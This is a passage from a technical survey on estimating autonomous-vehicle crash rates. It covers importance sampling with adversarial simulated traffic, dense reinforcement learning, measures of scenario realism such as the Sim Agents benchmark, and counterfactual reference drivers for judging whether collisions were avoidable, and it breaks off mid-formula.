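Now suppose the tester raises the probability of the cut-in to 0.1, which gives it a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. One test in 100 ends in a crash, and the average result is 0.01 × 0.0001, which is still one in a million. The variance of a single result is 0.01 × 0.0001² − p² = 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or 99 times p². The relative standard error is √(99/n), which falls to 10% after 9,900 tests. Both methods need to observe about 100 crashes, but importance sampling needs only about one ten-thousandth as many tests.

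### How the weights get out of hand

A real test drive involves many decisions by many drivers. If the tester changes the probabilities of several decisions, the weight of the whole drive is the product of their separate weights:

W(x) = Π P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)

Here uₖ is what the other road users do at step k, and sₖ is the state of the traffic at that moment.

Suppose that the tester in the cut-in example also makes other cars brake more often, raising the probability from 10% to 50% at each decision, and that this braking has no effect on the crash. Each such decision multiplies the weight by 0.2 if the car brakes and by 1.8 if it doesn't. These factors average 1, so the estimate stays unbiased. But their squares average 1.64, so each irrelevant decision raises the number of tests needed by about 64%:

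| Irrelevant decisions changed | Tests for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 |
| 10 | 1.4 million |
| 20 | 198 million |

Four cars that each make one decision a second for five seconds make 20 decisions in total, which is already enough to make importance sampling worse than plain sampling. In a typical drive, the extra factors shrink the weight to about 1/27,000 of its proper size, but in about one drive in a million they multiply it by more than 100,000. Until the sample includes some of these rare drives, the estimate will usually be much too low. The error bars will also be too narrow, because the tester calculates them from the same weights.

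Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, give a lower limit for the variance:

σ² ≥ P(A)² (e^D − 1)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the best possible test distribution. If the tester alters every vehicle's behaviour at every step, D grows in proportion to the number of vehicles times the number of steps, so the variance grows exponentially.

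### Altering traffic only at critical moments

Feng and colleagues avoid this growth by leaving nearly all the traffic alone. Most crashes involve few vehicles and develop quickly, so only a few decisions need to change. Their simulator, which they call a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, goes through these steps once a second:

1. For each nearby car, it looks up how likely each of 33 actions is in recorded driving. The actions are a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration.
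2. It multiplies each probability by the estimated chance that the action would lead to a crash with the ego vehicle. The product is the action's criticality, V(u).
3. It adds up the criticality of each car's actions. The car with the highest total, C, becomes the adversary for that moment. If every total is zero, nobody does.
4. It draws the adversary's action from a mixture of ordinary and dangerous behaviour, and all other cars drive normally.

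The mixture is:

q(u) = ε P(u) + (1 − ε) V(u)/C

Suppose the adversary's only dangerous action is a cut-in with an ordinary probability of 0.1%. With ε at 0.5, its probability rises to just over 50% and its weight is about 0.002. The other actions become half as likely, so each has a weight of 2. Because q(u) is never less than ε times P(u), no single moment can multiply the weight by more than 1/ε. This limits the effect of errors in the crash chances from step 2.

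They will often be somewhat wrong because the tester can't see inside the ADS. Feng and colleagues estimate them with a surrogate for the ego vehicle, built from two standard models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes.

The tests used two simulated vehicles on 400-metre stretches of highway, one that followed rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. The simulator altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the ego vehicle. Testing continued until the confidence interval extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate. Plain sampling needed about 500 times as many tests to reach this precision for the rule-based vehicle, and about 6,000 times as many for the trained vehicle. On 500 processor cores, testing the trained vehicle took between 4 and 17 seconds, depending on ε, instead of 65 hours.

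The learned vehicle was also safer, crashing once every 1.5 million miles compared with once every 513,000 for the rule-based vehicle. A larger gain for the safer vehicle makes sense, because plain sampling needs more tests as crashes become rarer. Feng and colleagues also found that the learned vehicle's weighted rates for five types of collision matched those from plain simulation. The learned vehicle was the harder case to check because the surrogate used the same driver models as the rule-based vehicle.

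### Learning when to attack

In the 2021 method, a fixed formula sets how often the adversary attacks. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaces the formula with a neural network. A criticality calculation still selects the adversary and its manoeuvre, but the network sets the probability of an attack.

The network's reward comes directly from the variance of the estimate. A test drive x earns:

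r(x) = −I(x) W_π(x) W_b(x)

The reward is zero unless the drive ends in a crash. W_π is the weight the drive would have under the policy the network is learning, and W_b is its weight under the policy that collected the training data. A crash that is common in ordinary traffic but rare under the network's policy has a large W_π and receives a large penalty. The network reduces the penalty by making that crash more likely in the tests.

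Nearly every drive earns zero reward, so Feng and colleagues use dense reinforcement learning, the remedy that Liu and Feng propose for noisy training. It deletes the moments when no nearby car could endanger the ego vehicle and joins the rest together. In the main highway experiment, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. Feng and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. It made no progress, while the dense version learned to cause crashes.

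The training data come from a fixed policy that attacks with a probability of 1% at critical moments. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own data instead, it produced more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. The network isn't penalized for crashes it no longer produces, so it can improve its score by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to estimate.

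With the fixed policy, the estimates agreed with plain simulation. In the main experiment, 0.32% of the altered drives ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the rates matched for each type of crash, as did the distributions of impact speed and of near misses. The number of tests needed for the same 30% precision fell sharply:

| Setting | Plain sampling | With learned attacks | Reduction |
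|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The reductions don't count the computing needed to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores.

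The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware on two test tracks in Michigan. It drove alone and received the positions of simulated vehicles by radio, so the test covered planning and control but not the detection of other traffic. The reductions of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times in simulation are a better guide to what the method achieves than the much larger reductions on the tracks. With the full traffic model, the track tests would still have taken about 10,000 laps, so Feng and colleagues switched to a simpler one. The plain-sampling figure of 25 million laps must also be a calculation, since nobody drove that many for comparison.

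### Crashes that the surrogate misses

Importance sampling is efficient only if the tester has a fair idea of what makes the ego vehicle crash. Suppose that the ego vehicle in the cut-in example also crashes in one of every million drives without a reckless cut-in, because of a fault that the surrogate doesn't share. The true crash rate is then two in a million. Of the 9,900 tests, about 8,900 contain no cut-in, and the chance that any of them exposes the fault is below 1%. More than 99% of testers would therefore report a rate of about one in a million, half the true rate, with a 10% standard error. The few others would see one crash with a weight of 1.1 and report a rate more than 50 times too high. The estimate is still technically unbiased, because its average over all testers is the true rate.

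*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) identifies this weakness in the 2021 method and combines several surrogates to cover more kinds of failure. Their mixture starts from the prediction:

Q_α = α₁Q₁ + α₂Q₂ + … + α_J Q_J

Each Q is one surrogate's estimate of the chance that a given action in a given situation leads to a crash. The coefficients α are nonnegative and add up to 1. As test results come in, the program estimates the real vehicle's crash chances, concentrating on situations where they differ most from the prediction, and adjusts α to reduce the squared error. This approach was more efficient than plain sampling and the 2021 method in overtaking scenarios with several vehicles, but it can still miss a fault that none of the surrogates has.

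Stopping a test as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough makes the problem worse, because the interval is often narrowest just before a heavily weighted crash appears. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists stopping rules and how to estimate the risk that remains after testing among the field's unsettled questions. A sensible precaution is to run some plain simulation as well and investigate every crash that the surrogate did not predict.

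### Testing a complete driving system

Liu and colleagues use the 2021 method for their Driving Intelligence Test. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track with intersections, roundabouts and city streets, which took 936 hours on several cloud servers. The simulator multiplied the predicted probability of each collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. Without separate limits, the far more common intersection collisions would have dominated the test.

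The estimated rate of 3 crashes per thousand miles is so high that importance sampling was hardly necessary. Measuring it to within 20% would take about 32,000 miles of plain simulation, compared with about 32 million for a system as safe as the average human driver. The result is useful mainly as a trial of the procedure, and engineers learned more from the failures than from the rate. For example, Autoware did not slow down for cars that were clearly about to force their way into a roundabout, because it had the right of way. Laps on which Autoware got stuck did not count towards the rate, so a system that often stops in traffic could get a misleadingly low crash rate.

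The same study tried both tests on real vehicles. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software faced ten cases from the Driver Licensing Test, in which low robotic platforms carried a dummy car or a dummy child into its path. The car used its own sensors and passed all ten. Ten passes are weak evidence about the failure rate. Even if the cases had been a random sample, a system that fails a quarter of such cases would pass all ten about once in 18 attempts.

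### A crash rate from 118 cases

*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects to importance sampling because even a few thousand tests may be too many for independent testers and government bodies. Robotic platforms and test tracks are expensive, and these organizations have small budgets and have to keep up with frequent software changes.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed set of 118 test cases, chosen from 55,920 ordinary 15-second stretches of driving and 90 crashes, all recorded in a large American study of everyday drivers. It describes each case by 48 features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance to the nearest vehicle. One algorithm picks cases that are spread widely across these features, including rare combinations. Another weights the 118 cases so that together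 they resemble the whole collection.

The tester adds up the weights of the failed cases, divides by the weighted distance driven and corrects for the excess of crashes in the collection. Dividing the result by the human crash rate gives what Qian and colleagues call "scaling risk". They did not test a real ADS, but they give two made-up examples. An ADS that fails five rare cases with tiny weights scores 0.0001, while one that fails five common cases scores about 14, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 29.5.

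As a check, Qian and colleagues scored the human drivers in their own data, who should get 1. The drivers' score was 1.18, with an interval from 0.44 to 3.14. A test this imprecise could identify a very dangerous system, but it could not reliably distinguish a system twice as risky as human drivers from one that is equally safe.

The formula also applies its correction for excess crashes to ordinary driving, which makes its estimate much lower than the weights imply. In the worse example, three of the five cases had weights above 0.02. Taken literally, a case with a weight of 0.02 represents one in every 50 stretches of driving, so an ADS that always failed it would crash about every 12 minutes. That is tens of thousands of times the human rate, whereas the formula gives 14 times. Scaling risk may be useful for comparing systems, but it is hard to accept as a crash rate.

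### Where the ordinary probabilities come from

Every weight contains P(x), so the estimate can be only as good as the naturalistic distribution. The 2021 study obtained this distribution from recordings made by instrumented cars in Michigan, restricted to dry highways in daylight and containing about 14,000 lane changes. For each combination of speed, gap and relative speed, the researchers counted how often drivers took each action. Counting works for a highway but not for a busy junction, where a driver may be responding to many vehicles at once and few combinations occur often enough to count.

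Yan, Zou and colleagues trained a neural network to simulate traffic at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan (*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, 2023). The network is a transformer, the type of model behind most language models, and it processes each vehicle roughly as a language model processes a word. From the recent movements of all the vehicles, it predicts a probability distribution for what each will do over the next 0.4 seconds. A second network is trained to distinguish simulated traffic from real traffic, and the first is trained to produce traffic that the second classifies as real.

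The recordings contain so few dangerous moments that the network makes small errors in these situations, which cause far too many simulated crashes. Yan and colleagues therefore check each step of the simulation for vehicles that are about to collide. Another network usually corrects these vehicles' movements, but with a certain probability the simulator lets the conflict go ahead. The team tuned this probability so that the simulated crashes matched police crash records.

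After tuning, the simulated roundabout had one crash per 8,000 kilometres of driving, compared with one per 8,300 in reality. Because the tuning targeted crash rates and crash types, this match shows that the tuning worked but isn't independent evidence that the model is right. The simulated near misses are better evidence. Their distances between vehicles and post-encroachment times were close to those in the recordings.

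Liu and colleagues use a simpler approach for their test track. Standard driver models never crash, so the team gives each simulated driver a small probability of temporarily overlooking a vehicle, traffic light or sign. They set these probabilities using five years of Michigan crash data. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, but here too the agreement is mostly a result of the tuning.

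A model that matches the overall human crash rate can still contain errors that matter to an ADS. If it has too many distracted drivers and too few who cut in aggressively, the two errors can cancel out in the human crash rate, but the model would still get the crash rate wrong for an ADS that copes well with distracted drivers and badly with cut-ins. Yan and colleagues add that people may drive differently around automated vehicles, and data recorded among human drivers doesn't capture that difference.

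### Behaviour missing from the model

Suppose reckless cut-ins are three times as common as the model assumes. The true crash rate in the example is then three in a million, but 9,900 tests still give an estimate of one in a million with a 10% standard error. More tests only narrow the error bars around the wrong number, because the error bars reflect only random variation in the simulated tests. When Feng and colleagues describe their estimates as unbiased, they mean that the estimates have the same expected value as plain simulation, not that they match the crash rate on real roads.

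A tester can check how much this kind of error could change the estimate without running any new tests. P(x) affects only the weights, so the tester can recalculate the estimate under a different assumption using the existing results. If doubling the assumed frequency of cut-ins nearly doubles the estimated crash rate, it is worth collecting better data on cut-ins before relying on the estimate.

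Recalculation doesn't help if the model leaves a behaviour out altogether. In the 2021 study, simulated cars could not brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can do in an emergency. An ADS that follows too closely might never hit the car ahead in that simulator, but still hit one that makes an emergency stop on the road. Plain simulation and importance sampling would give matching estimates of its crash rate, because both leave out the same crashes.

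Recordings can't rule out such behaviour unless they are very large. By the same reasoning as for crash-free miles, a kind of lane change that never appears among 14,000 independent examples could still make up as many as 1 in 4,700 lane changes. In the example, the reckless cut-in had a probability of only 1 in 100,000 but caused every crash.

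## Judging whether a generated scenario is realistic

To estimate a crash rate, a tester needs to know how often each behaviour occurs in ordinary traffic. Researchers who call a generated scenario realistic often make a weaker claim, for example that a car could physically move that way or that a human driver might plausibly drive that way.

### One cut-in, three meanings

Suppose the ego vehicle and another car are travelling at about 25 m/s in neighbouring lanes. The other driver is about to miss an exit, crosses into the ego vehicle's lane in 3 seconds and ends up 8 metres ahead. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the sideways acceleration follows a sine wave, it peaks at 2.4 m/s². Tyres can easily deliver that, so the manoeuvre is physically possible. It is also plausible human behaviour, because drivers do cut across to reach exits.

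Suppose one in 2,000 recorded cut-ins is this tight, but one in three generated cut-ins is. Such tight cut-ins are then about 670 times too common in the generated set. Making individual cut-ins look more natural would not correct this, because frequency is a property of the whole set.

A tester looking for faults needs scenarios that are possible and plausible, but can ignore how often they occur until deciding which faults to fix first. A tester estimating a crash rate needs scenarios at their real frequencies, or at least needs to know how far the tests depart from them, so that each tight cut-in can count as 1/670 of a real one. Training requires plausible behaviour in a sensible mixture. Nie and colleagues warn that physically possible but extremely unlikely behaviour can make a planner too cautious, although they accept more extreme scenarios for stress tests. Physical possibility may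 be enough for testing whether the brakes respond in time.

### Checking the motion

Physical possibility is the easiest part of realism to check. A program calculates acceleration and jerk along each path and flags values that no car could reach. If the driver in the example crossed the lane in one second instead of three, the sideways acceleration would peak at 22 m/s², nearly three times what tyres can deliver. But this check misses behaviour that is physically possible yet implausible, such as a car braking at 7 m/s² on an empty road for no reason.

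Testers also count how often simulated vehicles leave the road or overlap one another, though the right target isn't always zero. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, examined 5,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Because the recordings show ordinary driving, Cornelisse attributes most of these events to labelling errors. A generator's rates therefore mean little unless the tester calculates the same rates for the recordings.

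Researchers also disagree about whether leaving the road makes a scenario less realistic. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) treats a high off-road rate as a sign of poor realism. Stoler and colleagues do not penalise adversaries for leaving the road, because vehicles often do so in real crashes.

The likelihood of a path under a traffic prior is a more direct measure of plausibility, but the prior is least reliable for rare behaviour. Likelihoods from different priors are also hard to compare, because each model divides motion into steps and possible actions differently.

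### Comparing distributions

To check frequencies, researchers compare the distribution of a quantity such as speed or braking in generated traffic with its distribution in recordings. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to shift to turn it into the other. For a single quantity x:

W(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(x) − F_Q(x)| dx

Here F_P(x) is the share of values in distribution P that are no greater than x. Suppose recorded drivers brake at 1 m/s² in 90% of braking moments and at 3 m/s² in the rest, and two generators produce these distributions:

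| Braking | Recorded | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 m/s² | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 m/s² | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 9 m/s² | 0% | 0% | 10% |

To match the recordings, 10% of A's values have to move from 5 to 1 m/s², so the distance is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 m/s². For B, the same share has to move from 9 to 1 m/s², so the distance is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 m/s².

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, one row of the table at a time. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. Both generators score 0.036 because the divergence ignores how far apart the rows are. The Wasserstein distance is therefore better at distinguishing slightly hard braking from extreme braking.

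Both measures can miss a single absurd manoeuvre. Phoolari and colleagues combine the accelerations and jerks of all road users, and their model controls up to 64 per scene. If one of 64 vehicles brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² for one second of an eight-second scene, the acceleration values shift by an average of only 8/(64 × 8) ≈ 0.016 m/s². Both measures also ignore the order of events. A car that brakes hard on an empty road and then coasts into a queue can have the same distribution as one that coasts along the empty road and then brakes hard at the queue.

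### The Sim Agents benchmark

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known public test of simulated traffic. It defines realistic road users as those that match the distribution of scenarios in real driving, so realism depends on how often events occur. This match is hard to measure because each recorded situation has only one recorded future, although many others were possible.

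The benchmark therefore asks how likely the recorded future would be in the simulator. It works as follows:

1. The entrant receives one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, at ten steps per second.
2. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, the evaluator puts the 32 × 80 = 2,560 simulated values into a histogram.
3. The evaluator looks up the recorded values. If a tenth of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded speed at some moment, the likelihood for that moment is 0.1.
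4. The evaluator averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time, converts the result back to a likelihood, and takes a weighted average over all the features.

Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists ten features in the current version. Four describe a road user's own motion. Three describe its closeness to others, including collisions and time to collision (TTC). The other three cover its position on the map and whether it runs a red light.

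In 2023, a model in which every road user kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.238, and the winning entry scored 0.517. Even 32 exact copies of the recorded future scored only 0.765, because the histogram mixes values from different moments. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists a score of 0.7855 for the model SMART-R1. Waymo changed the features in 2025, so the higher score doesn't mean that SMART-R1 is more realistic than the recordings. To compare models across years, *RLFTSim* (2026) applies the 2025 weights to older results and assumes a perfect traffic-light score for every model. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit results.

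Collisions and road departures make up half of the score. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of 32 perfect copies, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding many collisions to a single copy hardly changed it. Cornelisse also set every collision and road-departure label in the recorded paths to zero, to represent a driver who behaves like a human but never crashes or leaves the road. This driver scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Part of the difference between the leading models may therefore reflect how well they reproduce labelling errors.

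A model can also score well on realism while driving worse. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), driving policies trained by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.68, or 0.725 when human data kept them closer to human driving. SMART, which imitates recorded drivers, scored 0.755 although it collided more often and completed fewer trips. Its more human-like speeds and accelerations probably raised its score more than the collisions lowered it.

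*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the benchmark evaluates only selected road users. The paper adds rates of abnormal events for all moving road users.

The benchmark is a useful check on background traffic but a poor one on adversaries. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains few examples of rare behaviour. They also observe that several entrants removed collisions from their simulations, even though distracted drivers exist and a bad planner should sometimes collide with them. Most of the leading models also don't let the tester control what the traffic does. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* presents a controllable model that scores 0.7145. Phoolari and colleagues, whose model can produce attacks on request, did not submit it to the official evaluator.

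### Asking people or language models

Human judges can notice that a manoeuvre makes no sense even when every number is within its limits. But ratings need a comparison, which the ratings of ScenGE's videos lacked.

*Reality Bites* (2024) tested language models as judges of realism. It created 512 variations of 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, a public collection of generated scenarios. The researchers replayed all the variations and confirmed that they were still realistic, so a model that always answered "realistic" would have scored perfectly. The test therefore doesn't show how many absurd scenarios a model would catch, which a tester also needs to know before using the model to filter them out.

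### Does danger cost realism?

In three studies that made a single generator more aggressive, realism fell each time, and the loss grew as the attacks became stronger. When Nie and colleagues increased the weight on danger in tests with a replayed ego vehicle, the second half of the increase added fewer collisions than the first but raised the penalty for unnatural behaviour about six times as much. Similarly, *SaFeR* reports that giving the adversary a wider range of behaviour to choose from helped at first, but beyond a certain point it brought little benefit and made realism much worse. The loss of realism grew more gradually in Phoolari and colleagues' study.

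Some of this loss of realism comes from steering the model, whatever the goal. Phoolari and colleagues also steered their traffic towards safer driving. With 25 denoising steps, the share of road users that collided fell from 5.6% to 4.7%, but the distance from recorded motion rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Their strongest attack had a slightly smaller distance, 0.66, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the safety test used five times as many scenarios. With five steps, steering towards safety raised the distance only from 0.46 to 0.51.

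How much realism is lost as scenarios become more dangerous depends on the generator. Nie and colleagues describe the best available compromises as a Pareto front, on which any increase in danger reduces realism. A poor generator falls short of this front, so a better one can produce scenarios that are both more dangerous and more realistic. In Stoler and colleagues' comparison, GOOSE's scenarios were about as difficult for ego vehicles as those from SEAL with crash data, but their accelerations were five times as far from the recorded ones.

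*CounterScene* (2026) reports an improvement on both measures. Its method identifies the vehicle whose cautious behaviour prevents a collision and changes only that vehicle's path. Eight to ten seconds into a simulation, its collision rate was 22.7%, compared with 15.3% for STRIVE and 12.3% for a diffusion method called CCDiff. Its vehicles were on average 1.9 metres from their recorded paths, compared with more than 2.7 for STRIVE. But this measure favours a method that leaves most vehicles' paths unchanged, so the result doesn't show that the attacking car drove more plausibly. Montali and colleagues left this kind of distance out of their score because drivers usually have several realistic options.

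These results can't be combined into one ranking, because the studies measure realism in different ways:

| Study | Realism score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Phoolari and colleagues | Wasserstein distance for acceleration and jerk | Recorded motion of all road users |
| Stoler and colleagues | Wasserstein distance for heading and acceleration | The adversary's recorded path |
| *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* | Jensen–Shannon divergence for speed and acceleration | The original scenarios |
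| *CounterScene* | Average distance between paths | Recorded paths |
| Li, Ge and colleagues | Fit to a bell curve, and Wasserstein distance for speed | A bell curve and a target speed distribution |

Li, Ge and colleagues test whether speeds follow a bell curve because CARLA has no recordings of human drivers for comparison. They cite traffic studies to support this test, but city speeds may well have two peaks, one for waiting cars and one for moving cars. Their results also show that realism rankings can change within one study. Of the four methods they used to control the vehicles around the ego vehicle, RIFT had the most realistic speeds when the ego vehicle used a rule-based planner (a distance of 4.26) and the least realistic when it used a learned planner (7.23). Guiding their own method towards collisions raised the collision rate from 5.7 to 20.8 per kilometre when the ego vehicle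 used the rule-based planner, but they report no realism score for that version.

### Drivers before a crash

All the scores in the table measure realism against ordinary driving, but drivers who are about to crash don't drive normally. Li, Cao and colleagues note that when an obstacle suddenly appears, some drivers brake hard, some swerve and others freeze. These scores penalise hard braking and swerving, although a test may need to include them.

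Suppose that in the seconds before real crashes, 60% of braking is at 1 m/s², 10% at 3 and 30% at 7. A generator that reproduced this distribution perfectly would be 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 m/s² from the recorded driving in the earlier example, so it would score more than twice as badly as generator B, which has no connection with real crashes. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* has this problem because it describes its scenarios as events outside the ordinary distribution, but scores them by how closely their speeds and accelerations match those of the ordinary scenarios it started from.

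A partial solution is to compare the background traffic and the lead-up with ordinary driving, and only the last few seconds with real crashes. Montali and colleagues suggest adding more close calls and collisions to the evaluation data. Both ideas require suitable crash records.

*Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared generated collisions with real ones by weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. The real set contained 282 collisions involving cars in automated mode, taken from reports companies filed in California. The generated set contained 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, which searched for failures of Apollo on simulated San Francisco roads.

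| Share of collisions | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Unusual road condition, such as roadworks | 3.2% | 0% |

The frequencies clearly differ, partly by design. DeepScenario used clear weather and rain equally often, so about half of its collisions happened in rain. The real figures are also an imperfect standard. It rained on about 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, but only 5% of the reported collisions happened in rain, perhaps because companies tested less in bad weather. Song and colleagues could not check this because the reports don't include how much the cars drove in each condition.

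Individual collisions looked much more alike. Song and colleagues encoded each collision's five attributes as a list of zeros and ones and measured the distances between the lists. The DeepScenario collisions had 24 different combinations of attributes, 17 of which exactly matched a combination in the real data. Song and colleagues concluded that the generated collisions were similar to real ones, despite the different frequencies.

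An exact match is weak evidence of realism, because the lists contain no speeds, distances or manoeuvres. It may mean only that both collisions were rear-end crashes on a dry road in daylight. DeepScenario's settings allowed two kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting, and it produced six types of collision, so the 24 combinations in the data are all the possible ones (2 × 2 × 6). The seven without a match aren't necessarily unrealistic. Some involve a pedestrian in the rain, and the California data contain only one pedestrian collision of any kind.

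The motion may have been less realistic than the matches suggest. DeepScenario's lead developer told Song and colleagues that the simulator sometimes threw vehicles into the air after a collision. The simulator's maker had stopped supporting it by the time of the study, so Song and colleagues had to reconstruct each scenario from positions half a second apart. In 122 cases, these positions showed no contact between the vehicles, so the researchers had to infer the type of collision.

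Good crash data are scarce. According to Li, Cao and colleagues, SHRP-2, a large American study that recorded everyday drivers, captured only one or two thousand crashes, most of them minor. Police records cover millions of crashes but contain little detail about how the vehicles moved, and they omit 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. A generator that matched police records exactly would therefore produce too high a proportion of serious crashes.

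Small samples also make it hard to show that generated crashes are realistic enough. *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios* (2026) objects to ordinary significance tests because they are designed to detect differences, not to establish that two sets are similar enough. Suppose impact speeds have a standard deviation of 5 m/s. With only 20 real crashes, a test could easily miss a 2 m/s difference in average speed. With 10,000 real and 10,000 generated crashes, it would probably detect even a negligible difference of 0.2 m/s.

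The study instead uses a region of practical equivalence. The tester decides beforehand how large a difference between generated and real crashes is acceptable for the purpose, perhaps 1 m/s in average impact speed, and calculates the probability that the true difference is smaller. With 20 real crashes, the average is uncertain by about 1.1 m/s either way, so without other information, the tester could not be 95% sure that even a perfect generator meets that limit.

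## Separating avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones

A realistic cut-in can still make a collision unavoidable. If a car enters the lane 2 metres ahead of the automated car and is 10 m/s slower, they collide 0.2 seconds later. Good and bad planners both crash, so the collision doesn't reveal a fault that an engineer could fix.

Unavoidable collisions also distort comparisons between planners. Suppose a generator makes planner A crash 300 times and planner B 200 times, and 190 of each planner's crashes were unavoidable. A has one and a half times as many crashes as B in total, but 11 times as many avoidable ones (110 versus 10).

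### Replacing the driver

The usual way to separate the two kinds is a counterfactual test. The tester takes a run that ended in a collision and simulates it again with the adversary on exactly the same path. This time a reference driver, which is a model of a competent driver, controls the ego vehicle. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, count a collision against the ADS if:

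C(ADS, τ) = 1 and C(reference driver, τ) = 0

Here τ is the adversary's path, and C is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. A collision can be avoidable without the ADS being legally at fault. For example, the other driver may be at fault for a reckless cut-in even if a competent driver in the ADS's place would have avoided the collision.

Whether a collision counts as avoidable can depend on when the reference driver takes over. In the earlier tailgating example, the ego vehicle follows 5 metres behind a car that suddenly brakes at 8 m/s². A reference driver who takes over at that moment and needs 1.15 seconds to respond hits the other car before braking, because the gap closes by 5.3 metres in that time. The test would then classify the crash as unavoidable, even though the ADS caused it by tailgating. A reference driver who had been in control from the start would have kept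 a longer gap.

Fixing the adversary's path can also make the collision look easier to avoid. If the reference driver had braked early, a trained adversary might have braked too.

### The reference drivers

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets international rules for cars that keep their lane on motorways without a human driving. It describes two reference drivers. The first, the careful and competent driver, ignores a car in the next lane until it drifts more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Over the next 0.6 seconds, the braking builds to 0.774 g (7.59 m/s²).

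If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the gap closes as follows:

- 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking
- 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, which reduces the closing speed to 7.7 m/s
- 7.7² / (2 × 7.59) = 3.9 metres at full braking

The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the other car drifts too far. A cut-in at 25 metres is avoidable, but at 12 metres only half a metre is left when braking starts, and the cars collide at nearly 10 m/s.

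The driver also brakes only if TTC is below 2 seconds, and in the 25-metre case TTC starts at 2.5 seconds. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) applies this condition after the 1.15 seconds have passed. By then TTC is 1.35 seconds, so the driver brakes at once. If the driver instead started to react only when TTC reached 2 seconds, the gap at that point would be 20 metres and the cars would collide at about 4 m/s. A small difference in how a tester programs the rule can therefore change whether a collision is classed as avoidable.

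The regulation's second reference driver, the fuzzy safety model, brakes in proportion to the risk. It first checks whether the other car is likely to move into the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has passed. It then computes two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when hard braking by the other car would leave the ego vehicle unable to stop in time, and it produces gentle braking of up to 4 m/s². The critical score rises when a collision is close at the current speeds, and it increases the braking to as much as 6 m/s². The model responds after 0.75 seconds.

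With the ego vehicle at 25 m/s and the other car at 15 m/s, gentle braking starts at a gap of about 85 metres and reaches its maximum at 57. The critical score starts to rise at 20 metres. The model avoids a collision in the 25-metre cut-in with gentle braking alone. It crashes at 12 metres, unless the other car drifts across slowly enough for the model to start braking well beforehand.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, starts from a safe following distance:

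d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max))

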